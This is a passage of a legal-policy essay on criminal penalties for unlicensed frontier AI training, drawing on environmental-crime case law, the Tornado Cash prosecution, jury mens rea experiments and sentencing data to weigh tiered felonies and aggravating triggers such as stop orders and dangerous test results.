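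Prosecutors tried Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, under the new policy. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the registration part of the Section 1960 charge and kept the part about criminal funds. On August 6, after a four-week trial in New York, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Jurors deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025).

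The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, notes that the conviction was under the criminal-funds clause. The April policy did not restrict that clause, which can apply even to a fully licensed business. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would treat a company whose only offense was a missing license. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department would not approve new charges under the clause against developers of truly decentralized software who do not control users' money.

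Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. Failla has said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play". She heard arguments in 2026 but signaled that she might not rule soon, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

### Proving that a developer knew the rule

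Concealment is often the best evidence of willfulness. The Ninth Circuit held that Weitzenhoff and Mariani had adequate notice of the law partly because of the "considerable pains" they took to hide the dumping. They forbade staff to discuss it and repeatedly told health officials that nothing was wrong. One employee testified that Weitzenhoff said the authorities could do nothing if everybody stuck together. Their felony did not require proof of willfulness, but this evidence would have strongly supported it.

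Secrecy alone is weaker evidence of guilt in AI because laboratories routinely hide training runs from competitors, using code names and confidentiality agreements. A jury should not treat that as guilt. Hiding a run from the agency is stronger evidence. If a developer tells an inspector that a cluster is idle while it is training a model, that is hard to explain unless the developer knew the agency would object.

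False filings are better evidence because they are addressed to the government. Every month, Hopkins signed a certificate stating that he was "aware that there are significant penalties" for false information. An AI agency could put a similar statement on a quarterly form for large clusters and have the signer acknowledge that runs above 10^26 operations require a license. The signer could not then plausibly claim to be unaware of the rule.

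Repeated violations also help prove a defendant's mental state. In a case from the Eighth Circuit, the meatpacker John Morrell submitted false pollution reports for 16 of the 17 months from August 1991 to December 1992, too many to be a slip. Even so, the jury convicted one individual defendant on only 11 of 30 counts and the other on one of 17.

A developer might also split a run by training a model for 75 days, using 0.52 × 10^26 operations, and then transferring it to a sister company that trains it for another 75. If the law counts all the operations that went into a model, the split doesn't avoid the licensing requirement and is mainly evidence that somebody knew the threshold. If it counts each company's operations separately, Congress has left a loophole that makes the split lawful.

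Most interruptions to a training run are innocent. Engineers save copies of a model throughout a run, restart from them when hardware fails and sometimes move to another cluster. A split looks willful if it has no engineering purpose, costs extra and leaves each part below the threshold. But Ratzlaf won even though his cashier's checks also looked like evasion. Congress should therefore make it a separate offense to split a run to avoid the license requirement. Nobody can intend to avoid a requirement without knowing about it, so prosecutors would not need to prove anything further about the developer's knowledge of the law.

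A developer that deliberately avoids learning its total training compute can still be guilty of a knowing felony. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A manager who expects a run to cross the threshold and has the compute meter switched off would be in the same position. In *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), a tax case, the Third Circuit let jurors rely on deliberate ignorance to find that a defendant knew the law, so a company that told its lawyers not to look into licensing could also be at risk under a willfulness requirement.

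### One felony or two

Congress could create a single felony for knowing violations, as in the Clean Water Act. This would be the easiest to prove, and defendants could not defeat the charge with a private legal opinion. Its main weakness is that the same maximum sentence would apply to executives who knew the rule and lied to inspectors for five months and to a newcomer who had never heard of the rule. Three years would be lenient for the executives, but ten would be harsh for the newcomer. Judges can go below the maximum but not above it, and a high maximum gives prosecutors leverage over the newcomer.

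If the only felony required willfulness, as in export and atomic energy law, people would not go to prison for breaking a rule they did not know about. But this approach would also protect some people who deserve less sympathy, such as a founder who trains one model across forty small data centers and sincerely believes that this makes forty separate runs. Under *Cheek*, an honest belief is a defense even if it is unreasonable, so the company would owe a civil penalty but the founder would escape the felony.

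With two grades, a developer that knew its training total and knew it had no license would commit the lower felony. It would commit the higher one if it also knew that the law required a license. A jury that doubted the developer knew about the requirement could still convict it of the lower felony. Jurors would find this distinction easier to apply than the one between recklessness and knowledge, because they would be deciding whether the company knew about a particular rule, and a letter from the agency might be enough to prove that. If the letter reached the knowing developer on day 146, continuing to train until day 150 would be willful.

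A fair objection is that hardly anyone would fall into the lower grade once those letters had gone out. Those left would mostly be newcomers the agency had missed and companies with bad legal advice. The lower felony would also be a natural plea bargain for defendants charged with the higher one, which would help prosecutors whether their evidence was strong or weak.

The best reason to keep the lower grade is that it covers companies that act on bad legal advice. Mayer Brown concluded from Storm's conviction that cryptocurrency businesses should ask lawyers whether they need a license. With two grades, honestly believing a lawyer's wrong answer would be a defense only to the higher felony. Relying on the same answer from the agency would be a complete defense. Existing law recognizes such a defense, called entrapment by estoppel, for people who reasonably rely on an authorized official's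 statement that their conduct is legal. Weitzenhoff and Mariani tried to use it and failed because they could not point to any such statement. The Ninth Circuit added that managers with a genuine desire to obey the law would have asked the authorities first.

Two grades therefore seem the best design, provided that the lower one has a modest maximum and Congress defines "knowingly" and "willfully." "Knowingly" should mean knowing that the total exceeds the threshold and that the developer has no license, whether or not the developer knew it needed one. "Willfully" should mean knowing that the licensing law requires a license for the run. Under the Justice Department's present approach to regulatory crimes, prosecutors might rarely charge the lower grade alone, and a developer that relied on a convenient legal opinion would usually face only a fine.

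## Adding danger to others as an aggravating fact

The mental-state requirement in the felonies for knowing and willful violations covers only what the accused knew about the violation. Knowing endangerment also requires proof that the accused knew the violation put someone else in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the Clean Water Act, that proof raises the maximum prison term from three years to fifteen.

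### What the accused must know about danger

In *Criminal Sanctions Applicable to Federal Water Pollution Control Measures*, Air Force lawyer Jerald Thompson (1991) traced the offense to a 1980 amendment to the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. The Clean Water Act's version is based on that amendment.

The offense does not require that anyone be hurt. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) set its starting level at 24, which meant 51 to 63 months in prison for a first offender before adjustments, and allowed a longer sentence if somebody died or was seriously injured.

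"Serious bodily injury" covers a substantial risk of death, unconsciousness, extreme pain, lasting and obvious disfigurement, and lasting damage to a limb, an organ or a mental faculty. Financial loss does not count, so the ability to empty a million bank accounts would not make a model a danger to others in this sense.

Because a colleague's knowledge does not count against an individual, Thompson concluded that the responsible-officer doctrine does not belong in the endangerment tier. A head of research who never saw the test results is therefore innocent of endangerment, even if many colleagues had read them.

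Evidence that she had avoided seeing the results would still count against her. If she had told the safety team to send them only to an outside lawyer, jurors could infer that she already suspected what they would show.

### Four cases about workers

The first conviction under the hazardous-waste version was of a company that recycled used chemical drums in Colorado. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc* (1989), government experts testified that solvents had put three employees at risk of a syndrome that impairs thinking and personality. Two of them certainly had it, and all three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

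Protex argued that a greater chance of an unspecified cancer at an unspecified time was not a serious injury. The court called this argument callous but relied mainly on the evidence of mental impairment.

Protex also objected to the trial judge's definition of "imminent danger" as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious bodily injury" unless somebody remedied it. The company wanted the definition to use "substantially certain", a phrase from the waste law. The Tenth Circuit replied that the phrase described the defendant's state of mind, not the odds of injury. Under the waste law, then, a defendant must be practically certain that there is a danger, but need not be certain that anyone will be harmed.

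Allen Elias owned a fertilizer company in Idaho. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Allen Elias* (2001), in August 1996 he ordered four workers to clean a 25,000-gallon tank holding a ton or more of sludge containing cyanide. Two of them went in wearing ordinary work clothes and came out with sore throats. The next morning Elias promised safety equipment, provided none, and told them to continue. After about 45 minutes one of the men, Scott Dominguez, collapsed. Elias told the fire chief and the doctor that there was no cyanide in the tank.

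Dominguez suffered permanent brain damage, according to the Justice Department. Elias received 17 years for the endangerment and three related crimes, then the harshest sentence ever imposed for an environmental crime in the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Prison Term for Exposing Employee to Poison Upheld* (2001). The appeals court struck $6.3 million in restitution because the restitution statute did not cover this crime.

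Elias's knowledge was fairly easy to prove. A companion memorandum, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Elias* (2001), cites as evidence that he had put the cyanide in the tank himself and that workplace safety inspectors had told him on other occasions that his precautions left a "substantial probability of death or serious physical harm". The prosecution did not have to show that he wanted to hurt anybody, whereas attempted murder requires an intent to kill. This difference probably answers Thompson's 1991 question of why prosecutors would ever charge endangerment when attempted murder carried up to twenty years.

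The third case involved a chemical plant in Brunswick, Georgia, where workers waded through wastewater containing mercury and a pool outside became known as "Lake Mercury". Its managers kept the plant running because they hoped to find a buyer. According to the Justice Department's *Hansen v. United States* (2002), Christian Hansen was sentenced to 108 months, his son Randall to 46 and the plant manager, Alfred Taylor, to 78, for endangerment and other crimes. The judge had told jurors that each man was responsible only for what he himself was aware of or believed, not for what he should have known.

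The Brunswick evidence is the closest of the four to a laboratory's safety tests. Federal health researchers measured mercury in 58 workers' urine and found that 29 exceeded the World Health Organization's recommended level. They sent Taylor an interim report in 1988 and a final one in 1991. The Eleventh Circuit held that the lead researcher's testimony helped prove both that the workers were in danger and that the three men knew about the workers' exposure. In an AI case, a written test report that reaches a named manager would likewise help prove both the danger and the manager's knowledge of it.

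The prosecution of John Borowski failed even though he knew of the danger. His Massachusetts company made optical mirrors and poured spent nickel and nitric acid baths down sinks that led to the public sewer. Employees bailed out the tanks with plastic buckets and had daily nosebleeds, rashes and trouble breathing. A jury convicted Borowski and the company of knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act, but the First Circuit ordered acquittals in *United States v. John Borowski* (1992).

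The decision depended on the Act's requirement that the defendant "thereby" endanger someone, meaning through the violation. The violation was letting the waste reach the public sewer, and the workers would have faced the same fumes if the sinks had stayed plugged. The First Circuit called the conduct "utterly reprehensible" but read the ambiguous wording in the defendants' favor, as courts do with criminal statutes.

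In all four cases the endangered people were the defendant's own employees, whom prosecutors could name and doctors could examine. Prosecutors had less success in a case involving danger to strangers. Geronimo Villegas, an executive of a medical laboratory, left vials of blood in the Hudson River. A jury found him guilty of endangerment, but the trial judge threw out those verdicts for lack of evidence, and the Second Circuit later overturned his remaining convictions on other grounds.

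### Carelessness that endangers people

Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has also made it a misdemeanor to negligently release a listed hazardous substance into the air and, in doing so, negligently put another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, compared with fifteen years for a knowing release by someone who knows of the danger.

Together, the water and air laws form a grid that sorts offenses by fault and danger. The prison terms are maximums for a first offense.

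| | Nobody in imminent danger | Somebody in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Water: 1 year. Air: generally no crime, only a civil penalty | Water: 1 year. Air: 1 year |
| Knowledge | Water: 3 years. Air: 5 years for most violations | Water and air: 15 years, if the defendant knew of the danger |

The two laws differ most in the top row. Careless water pollution is the same misdemeanor whether or not it endangers anyone, while careless air pollution is usually a crime only if it does.

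The air law's approach has some appeal for AI because it would answer critics who object to prison for a careless failure to ask permission. A developer that carelessly failed to count its training operations would owe only a fine unless its model also endangered people. But a company that does not count its operations has probably not tested its model either, so whether it had committed a crime would depend on a fact that nobody had checked. A licensing agency exists to examine models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. A misdemeanor for grossly negligent unlicensed training that requires no proof of danger would better protect that examination.

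### A danger with no one nearby

Suppose the endangering developer tests its model on day 120 and finds that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company keeps training without a license until day 150. Its managers know the total and have read the test report.

The managers' first defense would rest on *Borowski*. By day 120 the run has used about 0.83 × 10^26 operations, still under the threshold. If the violation begins only when the total passes 10^26 on day 145, the dangerous model existed more than three weeks before anyone broke the law, much as the fumes in *Borowski* existed whether or not the sinks drained. Congress could remove this defense by forbidding developers to start a run that they expect to exceed the threshold, because the whole run would then be the violation.

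Even then, the danger might not be imminent. If the finished model sits on an isolated computer with good security, nobody is in imminent danger under any definition. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in two weeks, the danger is much closer. It would arguably satisfy the definition in *Protex*, which depends on what a condition can reasonably be expected to cause and sets no time limit. But the managers would reply that publication creates the danger and training was only preparation. Prosecutors would have the strongest case if the managers knew that hackers were already inside the company's network and kept training anyway.

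Somebody else would also have to misuse the model before anyone died. A future poisoner's decision does not rule out present danger, just as the owner of a leaking gas tank cannot blame whoever lights the match. But it does make the odds much harder to estimate. If five of the company's engineers were asked for the chance that the model contributes to a death within a year, they might answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. A manager who sincerely believed the lowest figure would have a good defense, because the legal test is what the defendant actually believed. This test favors optimists, so a company could deliberately promote them to reduce its managers' liability.

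The factory cases involved a large chance of hurting a few people, whereas the usual worry about frontier AI is a small chance of hurting a great many. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is 100 deaths on average, far more than Elias was likely to cause. But few jurors would call a harm imminent when it had a 99% chance of not happening.

### The vagueness objection

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Protex and Elias both made a vagueness argument and lost.

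Elias's version bears more closely on AI. The waste regulation covered cyanide that could give off toxic gas "in a quantity sufficient to present a danger to human health", but gave no number. The Ninth Circuit held that a looser standard applies when a law is written for specialists in terms they understand. Chemical manufacturers used almost the same definition, so anyone in the business who knew the tank had held cyanide, and that workers had complained of feeling ill, would have recognized the danger.

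Frontier developers are specialists too, and courts would probably give Congress similar latitude. But the rule depends on a shared understanding, and AI companies do not yet agree on which capabilities are dangerous. Each large company sets its own risk thresholds and would continue to under the July FRONTIER Act, subject to minimum federal requirements. A ban on training a model "known to be dangerous" might survive a constitutional challenge and still leave an honest developer unsure when to stop.

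### Clearer triggers

Congress could instead tie the heavier penalty to an event that is easier to identify than imminent danger. The table compares four candidates. Each would aggravate the basic felony of unlicensed training, which prosecutors would also have to prove.

| Trigger | What prosecutors would also have to prove | Clear enough for a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing after a stop order | The defendant knew of the order and the training continued | Yes |
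| Training on after a dangerous test result | A required test showed a listed capability, the defendant knew the result and the training continued | Yes, if the agency fixes the test and the score in advance |
| Disabling a required safeguard | The defendant knowingly switched off a safeguard that the rules name | Yes |
| Knowing of a catastrophic risk | The risk met the statutory definition and the defendant was aware of it | No |

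A stop order gives the clearest warning. Thompson describes John Pozgai, who dumped fill on protected wetlands without a permit. Officials told him in April 1987 that he needed one. They sent him a cease-and-desist order in September and two notices of violation in December, and a court order followed in August 1988. He kept filling throughout, so nobody could argue that he had misunderstood. He received three years in prison and $200,000 in fines.

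The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require an emergency order to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity" and to give a timeline for compliance. It also seems to prevent a defendant from contesting a final order's validity in an enforcement case, so a jury might never consider whether the model was dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because defendants could have challenged the rules earlier.

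A provisional order under the bill is harder to defend. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review it until a final order replaced it. A developer could go to prison for defying an official's preliminary judgment, and the only recourse in the meantime would be a hearing before the same department. It would be fairer to reserve the felony for final orders or to allow quick review by a judge. A stop order also cannot help with a training run that the government has not discovered.

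A dangerous test result can serve as the aggravating fact even if the government does not know about it. The agency would publish a list of dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with nerve agents, with a test and a threshold score for each. It could require a test every 10^25 operations, or about every two weeks for the hypothetical run. Prosecutors could then use one report to prove both the danger and the defendant's awareness of it, as they did at Brunswick. The rules should require the laboratory to send each result to a named executive, because the law would not assume that the executive knows what the testers know.

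The cyanide case shows the risk of relying on numeric limits. In 1985 EPA adopted an interim test that treated waste as hazardous above 250 milligrams of available cyanide per kilogram. The agency expected to propose a permanent limit that December but never finalized one, and the interim test stayed in its manual for thirteen years. Elias argued that his sludge would have passed, but the court held that the test identified waste that was definitely hazardous, and that waste below the limit was not necessarily safe.

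AI tests go out of date quickly. Their results also depend on effort, since a team that tries only a few simple prompts may miss what a determined user would find. The agency would need to specify how hard testers must try and whether a passing score protects the developer from the heavier charge. A passing score should, at least if the developer ran the test honestly. Skipping a required test would also have to be an offense, because otherwise the safest legal strategy would be not to test.

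Disabling a safeguard resembles the Clean Water Act's felony of tampering with a monitoring device. The rules might require a cluster to stay disconnected from the public internet during training, or to have a working emergency shutdown. Prosecutors would only need to show that the defendant knew the safeguard was on and had someone turn it off. Engineers have to take systems down for repair, so the rules would need an exception for short interruptions while the training run is paused. The requirement would also have to apply to every large cluster, because if it were only a license condition, an unlicensed developer would have no required safeguard to disable.

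### Catastrophic risk as a crime

The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk fits AI much better than "imminent danger" does. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three causes:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
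- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers models in development or storage, so it can apply before anyone has used the model. It names no particular victim and includes harm caused through other people's acts. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

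But the bill does not specify how likely a "material" risk must be. The engineers whose guesses ranged from 0.1% to 30% could all have read the definition carefully and still disagreed about whether their model met it. A jury would have to decide whether it did, and then what the manager had believed about that.

The definition would also make good safety work evidence of guilt. Under the same bill, large developers would have to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the government a summary, normally every three months. A company that did this candidly would give prosecutors their best evidence, so it would be safer from prosecution if it played down its findings. The bill also does not treat every catastrophic risk as wrongful. It defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

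The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce judge whether a catastrophic risk is present or impending, and people face prison only if they willfully defy the resulting order. Knowing about the risk is not itself a crime. A licensing law could similarly have officials apply the broad definition when they decide which runs to stop and which capabilities to list, and have jurors decide whether a particular person ignored an order, continued training after a listed result, or switched off a safeguard.

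That division leaves a gap. The endangering developer would face the heavier felony if its nerve-agent result came from a listed test. But if its engineers had found a danger the agency had not thought of, and no order had arrived, its managers would face only the ordinary felony for unlicensed training. Congress could keep a traditional endangerment offense for such cases, limited to defendants who actually believed that death or serious injury was the likely result. Prosecutors could seldom prove that belief, but a manager who held it and kept training would deserve the longer sentence.

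## How cases are sorted into tiers in practice

A licensing law could make grossly negligent violations a misdemeanor, knowing violations a felony, and willful violations a separate felony. Such a law would work as written only if people could sort cases into the right tier. Juries do little of this sorting, because most criminal cases end in a guilty plea. But lawyers negotiate pleas based on what they think a jury would decide, so it still matters whether jurors can tell the tiers apart.

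### Whether jurors can tell mental states apart

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested this online with 1,326 Americans, leaving out people with felony convictions to approximate a jury pool. They wrote 30 very short stories in which a man named John causes some harm. Each story had purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent and blameless versions that differed only in the middle sentence. In one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to get on with his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them.

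In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 stories and chose the mental state that best fitted John, with legal definitions on the screen. They were right for 88% of the blameless stories and 78% of the purposeful ones, but for only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. They would have been right 20% of the time by guessing. Nine criminal law professors who checked the stories beforehand were right 84% of the time overall.

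Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. They rated purposeful harm highest and negligent harm much lower, but rated knowing and reckless harm about the same. The ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six, participants thought John deserved more punishment when he was reckless. Definitions and practice made little difference.

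*The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether clearer wording would help, using 1,613 new participants. When a story said John realized there was "some risk" of harm, 70% of people correctly called him reckless, compared with 42% when he realized harm was "very likely". Even with the best wording, participants correctly identified only 59% of reckless stories overall, and they mistook most of the others for knowing. Better sorting did not change the punishments. In the experiment that revised only the definitions, participants gave average punishment ratings of 4.9 for knowing harm and 4.8 for reckless harm.

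Those experiments concerned results, such as an injury. The offense of unlicensed training depends mainly on existing facts, such as whether the total exceeds 10^26 operations and whether the developer has a license. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) tested facts of this kind with nine offenses, including selling alcohol to a minor and driving drugs across a border. Participants had to infer what John knew from the evidence, as real jurors do.

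When the evidence clearly showed knowledge, 81% of answers were correct. When John only had good reason to be suspicious, 40% called him reckless, 30% negligent and 28% knowing. The researchers accepted all three as plausible readings of that evidence, which is a problem for a law that sets a different penalty for each mental state. An executive whose engineers estimated a 60% chance of crossing the threshold would be in much the same position as John.

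People also convicted readily. When a statute mentioned no mental state, about two-thirds found John guilty on evidence that suggested only negligence. Ginther and colleagues note the "puzzling impotency" of an instruction requiring knowledge, so a developer should not rely on the judge's instructions to keep an executive who only had suspicions out of the felony tier.

These participants answered alone, after reading a paragraph or two. Federal jurors hear days of evidence, deliberate and must agree unanimously, which may correct some of the errors. No participant had to decide whether John knew the law, so the experiments provide no direct evidence on how well jurors would separate a knowing felony from a willful one.

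### How many tiers to have

Fewer tiers would mean fewer mistakes. The table regroups the 2018 answers to show how many would have been in the right tier if a law had merged two of the mental states.

| What the evidence suggested | No merger | Knowing and reckless merged | Reckless and negligent merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Awareness of a risk | 40% | 68% | 70% |
| Negligence | 53% | 53% | 81% |

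Shen and colleagues suggest that legislatures consider merging knowledge and recklessness, particularly in homicide law, if better definitions don't help. In Colorado, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one could bring probation. They also give reasons to keep the distinction, which are that it gives jurors and prosecutors more options and that the presence of a recklessness charge may make jurors less willing to convict for mere negligence.

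For unlicensed training, merging recklessness with gross negligence looks better. It sorts more of these cases correctly, and it fits a misdemeanor that starts at gross negligence and also covers executives who suspected the truth. But people find the remaining boundary, between recklessness and knowledge, the hardest, and it would separate a misdemeanor from a felony. Mandatory compute meters and reports to a named executive would help too, because jurors would more often have plain evidence of what the executive knew.

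### Whom prosecutors charge

Officials decide whether a case should be criminal long before a jury hears it. Uhlmann (2015), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, points out that mental-state requirements rule out criminal prosecution for only a small subset of environmental violations. Officials could bring many of the rest as criminal, civil or administrative cases.

David Uhlmann, a law professor who once led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, proposed that prosecutors reserve criminal charges for cases with at least one of four aggravating factors: serious harm, deception, operating outside the regulatory system, or repeated violations. Uhlmann (2014) then examined the cases that EPA had investigated and prosecutors had charged from 2005 to 2010. An update, Uhlmann (2017), found at least one factor for 96% of defendants and several for most. Charges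 were most likely when repetition was combined with another factor, according to Uhlmann's summary of the research.

This is good evidence that prosecutors were not pursuing trivial violations, but weaker evidence that the factors determined who was charged, because the study covered only cases that ended in charges. If most serious civil cases also involved repetition or deception, the 96% figure would be little evidence of how officials chose between civil and criminal enforcement. Uhlmann planned to examine a sample of civil cases for comparison.

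None of the four factors is a mental state, although deception is often good evidence of one. Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy observe in *Prosecuting Individuals for Crimes Under the U.S. Clean Water Act* that regulators would probably have handled many illegal discharges administratively if the polluter had reported them, and that the concealment made them crimes. An AI agency could expect the same pattern. A careful developer that reports its own miscount would pay a fine, while a developer that hides the same miscount would invite a criminal investigation.

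Uhlmann's other factors would be less useful for AI. Every unlicensed run takes place outside the regulatory system, so that factor would be present in every case. Few developers would do enough frontier runs to build a record of repeated violations, and most runs would cause no visible harm. Deception would therefore be the main way for prosecutors to separate serious cases from the rest.

Charging also depends on factors largely unrelated to the violation. Pierce Greenberg and colleagues found more federal environmental prosecutions from 2011 to 2020 in counties with higher socioeconomic status, while local air and water quality had no effect, according to the Rural Sociological Society's *Pierce Greenberg publishes article on federal environmental crime prosecution patterns*. Politics may matter too. Ozymy (2023) counted 282 environmental prosecutions during the first Trump administration,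 about 71 a year, and 914 during the Obama administration, about 114 a year. Prosecutors still pursued serious crimes consistently when they brought fewer cases. All these figures predate the May 2025 executive order discouraging prosecution of people who did not knowingly break a regulation.

### What defendants receive

Ozymy and Jarrell (2021), in *Illegal Discharge*, collected 828 Clean Water Act prosecutions of 1,495 defendants from 1983 to 2019, or about 22 prosecutions a year. The main defendant was a company in 58% of cases and an individual in 42%. The averages below are their totals divided by the number of cases in which each penalty was imposed.

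| Penalty | Cases | Total | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison, individuals | 250 | 5,269 months | 21 months |
| Probation, individuals | 536 | 21,963 months | 41 months |
| Fines and other payments, individuals | 517 | $31.6 million | $61,000 |
| Fines and other payments, companies | 461 | $1.2 billion | $2.6 million |

About 30% of cases led to prison, and in some of those, several defendants shared the total prison time. The company average is also misleading, because Transocean's $400 million after the Deepwater Horizon disaster makes up about a third of the company total. That total excludes BP's $4 billion, which would have more than quadrupled it.

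Individual sentences look lighter still in cases where no company was charged. Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy found 359 such cases from 1983 to 2021, in which 467 defendants were sentenced to a total of 2,893 months in prison. More than a fifth of that time came from one Florida case, in which eight people ran a labor camp that paid homeless workers in alcohol and crack cocaine and piped its sewage into a creek. Without that case, the average is about five months per defendant, including those who received no prison time.

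These totals combine negligent and knowing violations, so they can't show whether sentences rise with the tier, but they do show that the three-year maximum for a knowing violation is a poor guide to what a typical polluter receives. Uhlmann found in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime Redux* that from 2005 to 2014 environmental defendants went to prison less often than defendants in other regulatory cases, and that environmental defendants with more aggravating factors were more likely to be imprisoned. Blame does seem to affect sentences, though partly through facts that aren't part of the tier definitions.

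### How a case moves between tiers

An unlicensed run could begin as a civil case and become a criminal one. The licensing agency might demand the developer's logs to set a fine while prosecutors investigate the same run. The Supreme Court allowed such parallel inquiries in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a food and drug case, but suggested it might object if the government brought a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or hid its plans to prosecute.

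An agency can generally give its files to criminal prosecutors, but grand jury secrecy limits what they can share in return. Under the Fifth Amendment, an individual may refuse to answer questions, but a company has no such right and must produce its records.

This weakens the incentive that a no-fault fine gives careful developers to hand over their records. If one forecast in those records put the total above 10^26 operations, the developer may be giving prosecutors their best evidence. Its lawyers will want to know whether a criminal case is possible before they cooperate. An agency that wants quick disclosure could promise not to refer honest, promptly reported mistakes for prosecution, but the promise would be worth little unless the Justice Department agreed to it.

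A case can also drop to a lower tier at trial. A lesser included offense is a crime whose elements are all contained in a more serious one, so a jury that rejects the serious charge can convict on the lesser one. Federal judges give jurors this choice when the evidence could support the lesser charge and the two sides have a real dispute about the element that separates the charges. The knowing felony would be a lesser included offense of the willful one, because the willful felony would add only the requirement that the developer knew the law required a license.

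The misdemeanor is harder to treat as a lesser included offense because negligence involves a duty of care and a failure to meet it, which prosecutors need not prove in a case about knowledge. Congress should therefore copy the Model Penal Code's rule that proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Otherwise a defendant could argue that the misdemeanor is a separate crime and that the jury may not consider it.

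Offering jurors a lesser charge has risks for both sides. A divided jury may compromise on the misdemeanor even if some jurors seriously doubt that the defendant is guilty of anything. Without that option, jurors who are sure an executive did something wrong may convict on the felony rather than acquit. People in the experiments readily convicted on weak evidence of knowledge, so the misdemeanor option would probably protect more defendants than it harmed.

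Plea bargains move cases to a lower tier more often than juries do. Negligence pleas were sometimes a compromise in the Clean Water Act cases that Solow and Sarachan reviewed, and BP pleaded guilty to negligent discharge after admitting conduct that sounded reckless. The mismatch is even clearer in the case of Glenn Cooper, who managed a public sewage plant in Louisiana. He deliberately had his employees submit fraudulent water samples, but Ozymy and Jarrell report that prosecutors charged him and his employees with a negligent violation, although the researchers' later article also mentions false statements. Cooper received five years of probation and a $10,000 fine.

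The gap in sentences between tiers affects how much pressure prosecutors can put on defendants to plead guilty. Suppose they offer a manager a misdemeanor plea with six months in prison, and the manager cares only about expected prison time. If a felony conviction would bring 24 months, the manager should accept whenever the chance of conviction is above 25%. If it would bring 60 months, that threshold falls to 10%. A longer felony sentence thus lets prosecutors get guilty pleas in weaker cases, including some in which the manager is innocent.

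### Which facts go to the jury

In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to move a case into a higher penalty tier. Charles Apprendi had fired shots into a Black family's home and pleaded guilty to a weapons charge with a maximum sentence of ten years. The judge found it more likely than not that his motive was racial and sentenced him to twelve years under a hate-crime law. The Court reversed the sentence, holding that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum sentence, unless the fact is a previous conviction or the defendant admits it.

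If Congress creates a single crime of unlicensed training, a jury rather than a judge must therefore find that the developer knew about the license rule before the maximum sentence can rise from three years to ten. A jury must also find any aggravating facts that raise the maximum, such as a dangerous test result or a defied stop order.

The rule also covers large fines. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a company had stored mercury without a permit, which carried a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The sentencing judge accepted that the violation had lasted 762 days, which made the maximum fine $38.1 million, and imposed a fine of $6 million. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided how long the violation lasted. If an AI law set the maximum criminal fine at twice the cost of the run, prosecutors would have to prove that cost to a jury. A fixed maximum would be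 simpler, but it would not rise with the cost of training.

Below the maximum, judges have much more freedom. They can weigh facts the jury never considered, generally on the lower civil standard of proof.

### How sentencing guidelines narrow the gaps

The advisory federal sentencing guidelines convert the facts of an offense into points, and the points into a recommended range of months. They score negligent and knowing pollution alike, so the recommended sentences for the tiers can be much closer together than the penalties in the statute.

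Take a first offender who repeatedly discharged an ordinary pollutant without a permit. The guideline starts at level 6, then adds six levels for repeated discharges and four for the missing permit:

6 + 6 + 4 = 16, or 21 to 27 months

A guilty plea usually takes off three levels, which lowers the range to 12 to 18 months. A knowing polluter who pleads guilty could therefore receive 12 months. A negligent polluter with the same points could also receive 12 months, because the misdemeanor's maximum cuts off the rest of the range. The statute treats the knowing crime as three times as serious, but the two sentences could be identical unless the judge shortens the negligent polluter's sentence for lesser blame.

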